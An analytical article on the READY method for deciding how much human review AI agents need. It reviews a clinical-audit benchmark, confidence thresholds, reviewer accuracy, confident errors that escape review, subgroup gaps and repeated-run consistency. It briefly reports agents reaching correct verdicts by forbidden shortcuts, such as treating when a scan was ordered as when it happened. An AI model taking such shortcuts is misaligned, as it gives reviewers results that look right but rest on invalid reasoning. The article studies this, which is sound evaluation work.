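A threshold that just meets the target on one set of cases may have done so by luck. Chatrath and colleagues therefore split the 750 cases at random into a selection half and a test half. On the selection half, they looked for the threshold that required the least review while reaching 81% reliability, five points above the target. They then applied it unchanged to the test half. A system qualified only if the lower bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its reliability was at least 76%.

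Sonnet 5's threshold accepted 264 of the 375 test cases, and the published figures imply that 221 of those answers (83.7%) were right. The lower bound for that success rate is 79.5%, so the lower bound for reliability is

0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.826

Sonnet 5 qualified easily. The calculation allows for sampling error in the accepted answers but none in the assumed 90%. It also treats the share of reviewed cases as fixed, although the paper says a proper bound should let it vary. By a rough calculation, letting it vary would lower the bounds by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

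Across 31 reliability targets, 95% of the frozen thresholds qualified with the five-point margin and 46% without it. An organisation that tunes a threshold on its pilot data and reports reliability from the same data will probably overstate it.

### Which systems qualified

| System | Accuracy alone, selection half | Review needed | Reliability, test half | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
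| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4 costs $0.73 a case to run, and Sonnet 5 costs $0.92. But if a human review costs $20, the average cost per case, including review, is $8.57 with GPT-5.4 and $6.84 with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 is cheaper overall whenever a review costs more than about $2.

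The two systems' nearly equal accuracies, 72.8% and 72.5%, come from the selection half. On the test half, the paper's breakdown by verdict implies that GPT-5.4 was right about 69% of the time and Sonnet 5 about 75%, so the near-tie was partly chance. The test-half gap didn't cause the difference in review, because the thresholds were already fixed. That difference depends on the target. At a 71% target, the chosen thresholds sent 12.5% of GPT-5.4's audits and 12.0% of Sonnet 5's to review, and GPT-5.4 failed to qualify. At 80%, the figures were 59.2% and 41.6%.

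GLM-5.2 needed the least review in the study, and its reliability of 76.2% was above the target, but its lower bound was not. Perfect reviewers would not have raised the lower bound enough, since increasing *h* from 90% to 100% on a tenth of the cases adds only about one point. GLM-5.2 was as accurate as GPT-5.5 on the selection half but fell to about 71% on the test half, a drop that chance could easily produce. The evidence was insufficient to show that GLM-5.2 meets the target, but it does not show that GLM-5.2 is unreliable. More test cases might have settled the question.

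Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence values, so few thresholds were available. No threshold that left any cases to the model reached 81% on the selection half, so it qualified only because people reviewed every case. Two other Gemini systems also used about five values but needed only 38% to 39% review, so coarse confidence values don't fully explain the result. One of Gemini 3.1 Pro's thresholds, chosen for a lower target, sent 33.6% of cases to review and had a lower bound of 80.8% on the test half. That would have met the 76% target, but switching to it after seeing the test results would defeat the purpose of the test. A fresh set of cases could show whether this threshold works.

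The amount of review required also depends on what counts as success. An agent can reach the right verdict by a forbidden shortcut, such as treating the time a scan was ordered as the time it took place. When Chatrath and colleagues counted such audits as failures, average required review across all targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5 needed 41.6% review and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%, a gap of 5.3 points, about half the original. Chatrath and colleagues write that neither system is deployable under this stricter definition, but their table shows that both qualified.

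### Reviewers who are right 90% of the time

Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that 90% is an assumption and report a break-even value for each system, the lowest *h* at which its frozen threshold would still qualify. If *Y* is the target and *a*ₗ is the lower bound on the success rate of accepted cases, the break-even value is

*h*ₘᵢₙ = (*Y* − *c* × *a*ₗ)/(1 − *c*)

For Sonnet 5 it is (0.76 − 0.704 × 0.795)/0.296, or 67.7%. For GPT-5.4 it is 80.5%, and for GPT-5.6 Luna it is 89.0%, which leaves little room for error. This is the paper's most useful figure for a buyer because it replaces an untested assumption with a requirement that a pilot can test.

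Two results from the benchmark are compatible with the assumption about *h*. Chatrath and colleagues had clinicians check a sample of the answer key, and the clinicians agreed with 64 of 70 verdicts (91%). Two clinicians who judged the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of them, close to the 81% expected if each were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent.

However, those clinicians saw reports from three AI models, while a reviewer in READY would normally see one. They also judged a sample of all cases, whereas READY sends people the cases on which the agent is least confident, which are probably harder. When the three models split two to one, clinicians agreed with the answer key only 75% of the time. If *h* were 75%, only 5 of the 15 systems that qualified would still qualify with their frozen thresholds.

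Reaching the 90% figure would also require reviewers to catch most of the errors. On the test half, about 61 of the 111 Sonnet 5 audits sent to review were already right and 50 were wrong. Even if reviewers left every right answer alone, they would have to correct 39 of the 50 errors, or 78%, for 90% of the 111 audits to be right. The experts who reviewed AI scores of teaching videos objected to 44% of planted errors and 10% of roughly correct scores. Reviewers with those rates would get about 69% of the Sonnet 5 audits right, barely above the break-even value for that model. They would get about 70% of the GPT-5.4 audits right, well below the 80.5% required for that model. Clinicians with access to a patient's record may do much better, but that has to be measured.

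When Chatrath and colleagues assumed that full review provides 80% reliability instead of 90% and chose new thresholds, the average share of cases reviewed across all targets rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. At the 76% target, nine of the 16 systems needed review of every case. The announcement's claim that every system needs full review by a target of about 85% also results partly from the set-up, because adding the five-point margin to 85% gives 90%, the reliability that full review was originally assumed to provide.

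Because *h* may change with the threshold, a pilot can measure it by blind second review of the cases the threshold sends to people. The paper recommends using the lower bound on *h* in place of the estimate. If reviewers got 100 of 111 cases right, the lower bound would be about 84%.

### Confident errors that escape review

Better reviewers can't correct answers that are accepted without review. Sonnet 5 gave about 93 wrong answers on the test half, and 43 of them had high enough confidence to be accepted automatically. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, about 54 errors would remain, including those 43. Perfect reviewers would remove only the other 11.

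In one benchmark case, reviewing only low-confidence answers would have missed most of the errors. A patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, but nobody had tested it for infection, so the correct verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. The three correct answers had stated confidence of 0%, 50% and 95%. A threshold of 80% would have accepted 12 of the 13 wrong answers and sent two of the three correct ones to a person. Chatrath and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

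Raising the confidence threshold catches more of the errors the agent makes with high confidence, but it also gives reviewers more work. An organisation can also check some accepted answers regardless of confidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged cases after deployment. If the true error rate among accepted answers were 16%, a random sample of 400 would estimate it to within about four percentage points. Reviewers could use that estimate to check whether the threshold still worked, though errors outside the sample would remain uncorrected.

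### Limits for subgroups and severe errors

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that accepting only predictions above a confidence threshold generally raises average accuracy but can widen the gaps between groups. The risk is greatest where a system is confident about cases it often gets wrong.

Across the 16 clinical-audit systems, "yes" and "no" verdicts had almost the same average confidence, 89.4% and 89.1%, but 14% of "yes" verdicts were wrong compared with 34% of "no" verdicts. Accuracy also varied greatly by question. Systems averaged 91.7% on whether end-of-life care matched the patient's goals and 37.1% on a question about the severity of pneumonia. If an organisation accepted 70% of the pneumonia audits without review at that accuracy, and reviewers got 90% of the rest right, only 53% would end with the right answer, though the organisation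 could still meet an overall target of 76%.

To prevent this, an organisation could require each important group to meet its own target and choose a separate threshold for each. This takes far more data. The test half has only about 15 cases per question. If an agent handled all 15 alone and got 14 right, the lower bound would be about 72%, so a single error would make the agent miss a 76% target.

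A cruder option is to send a whole category of answers to people. When Chatrath and colleagues did this with all "lack of data" and "medically ambiguous" verdicts, the average review rate fell slightly, from 53.0% to 48.9%, because those verdicts were often wrong. They had expected the rule to waste reviewers' time, but even after this result they prefer to choose answers for review by confidence alone, since a fixed rule would not adapt if the verdicts became more reliable. A pilot could use both and recheck the rule whenever the model changes.

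For severe errors, READY allows organisations to limit conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. The organisation assigns a loss to each outcome, and a system passes only if the upper confidence bound on this average is below the limit. Chatrath and colleagues did not apply such a limit to the audits, and their 375 test cases would provide little evidence for estimating this average, because the worst 1% is fewer than four cases. Capping the rate of one specific severe error is simpler but also needs a large sample. If none of Sonnet 5's 264 accepted answers had contained such an error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.1%.

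*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that organisations agree on a minimum for each measure before they see the results, and keep the measures separate so that a good average can't compensate for a dangerous failure.

### Right every time

Another way to measure an agent's reliability is to give it the same task several times. Pass^k is the share of tasks the agent completes in all *k* attempts, while pass@k is the share it completes at least once. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) credits pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt but only 25% in all eight attempts.

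Recent agents still show large gaps. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each:

| Model | Average success | All 20 attempts | At least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 17.6% | 93.9% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of tasks, the highest share. GPT-6 Astra did so on 46.9%. If it had an independent 58.3% chance of success on every attempt at every task, that share would be only about 0.002%, so it must be dependable on nearly half of the tasks, with its failures concentrated on the rest. Kimi K3 can complete almost any of the tasks occasionally but few of them dependably.

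Coding agents are also inconsistent across just three attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores were two to three times higher when agents had to succeed at least once than when they had to succeed every time. On one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, the best of 13 agents completed 11% of tasks in all three attempts, and 11 agents scored zero.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. The cause of a low pass^k matters to an organisation because repeating the work can expose errors on tasks the agent sometimes solves, but not on tasks where it makes the same mistake every time. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times on 148 of the clinical audits, a subset with extra unclear cases. Each system gave the same wrong verdict all three times on 13.5% to 20.9% of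 these audits.

Unlike READY, pass^k doesn't account for human reviewers or their cost. An agent with a low pass^k may still be useful if reviewers see the cases it gets wrong, but a few severe failures that go unnoticed may make an agent unsuitable even if its pass^k is high. READY's results come from a single run of each audit, so they don't show how much the required review would vary between runs.

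An organisation could also use agreement between repeated runs, instead of stated confidence, to decide which cases people review. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict three times on 78.4% of the 148 audits, and 75.9% of those verdicts were right. If the organisation accepted those verdicts and reviewers got 90% of the remaining audits right, reliability would be 79% (0.784 × 0.759 + 0.216 × 0.9), compared with an average accuracy of 70.3% for the system alone. People would review about a fifth of the audits, and the three runs would cost about $3.36 per audit at $1.12 a run. That may be worth paying if a review costs $20, but the organisation would accept the wrong verdict on the 18.9% of audits where the system made the same mistake three times.
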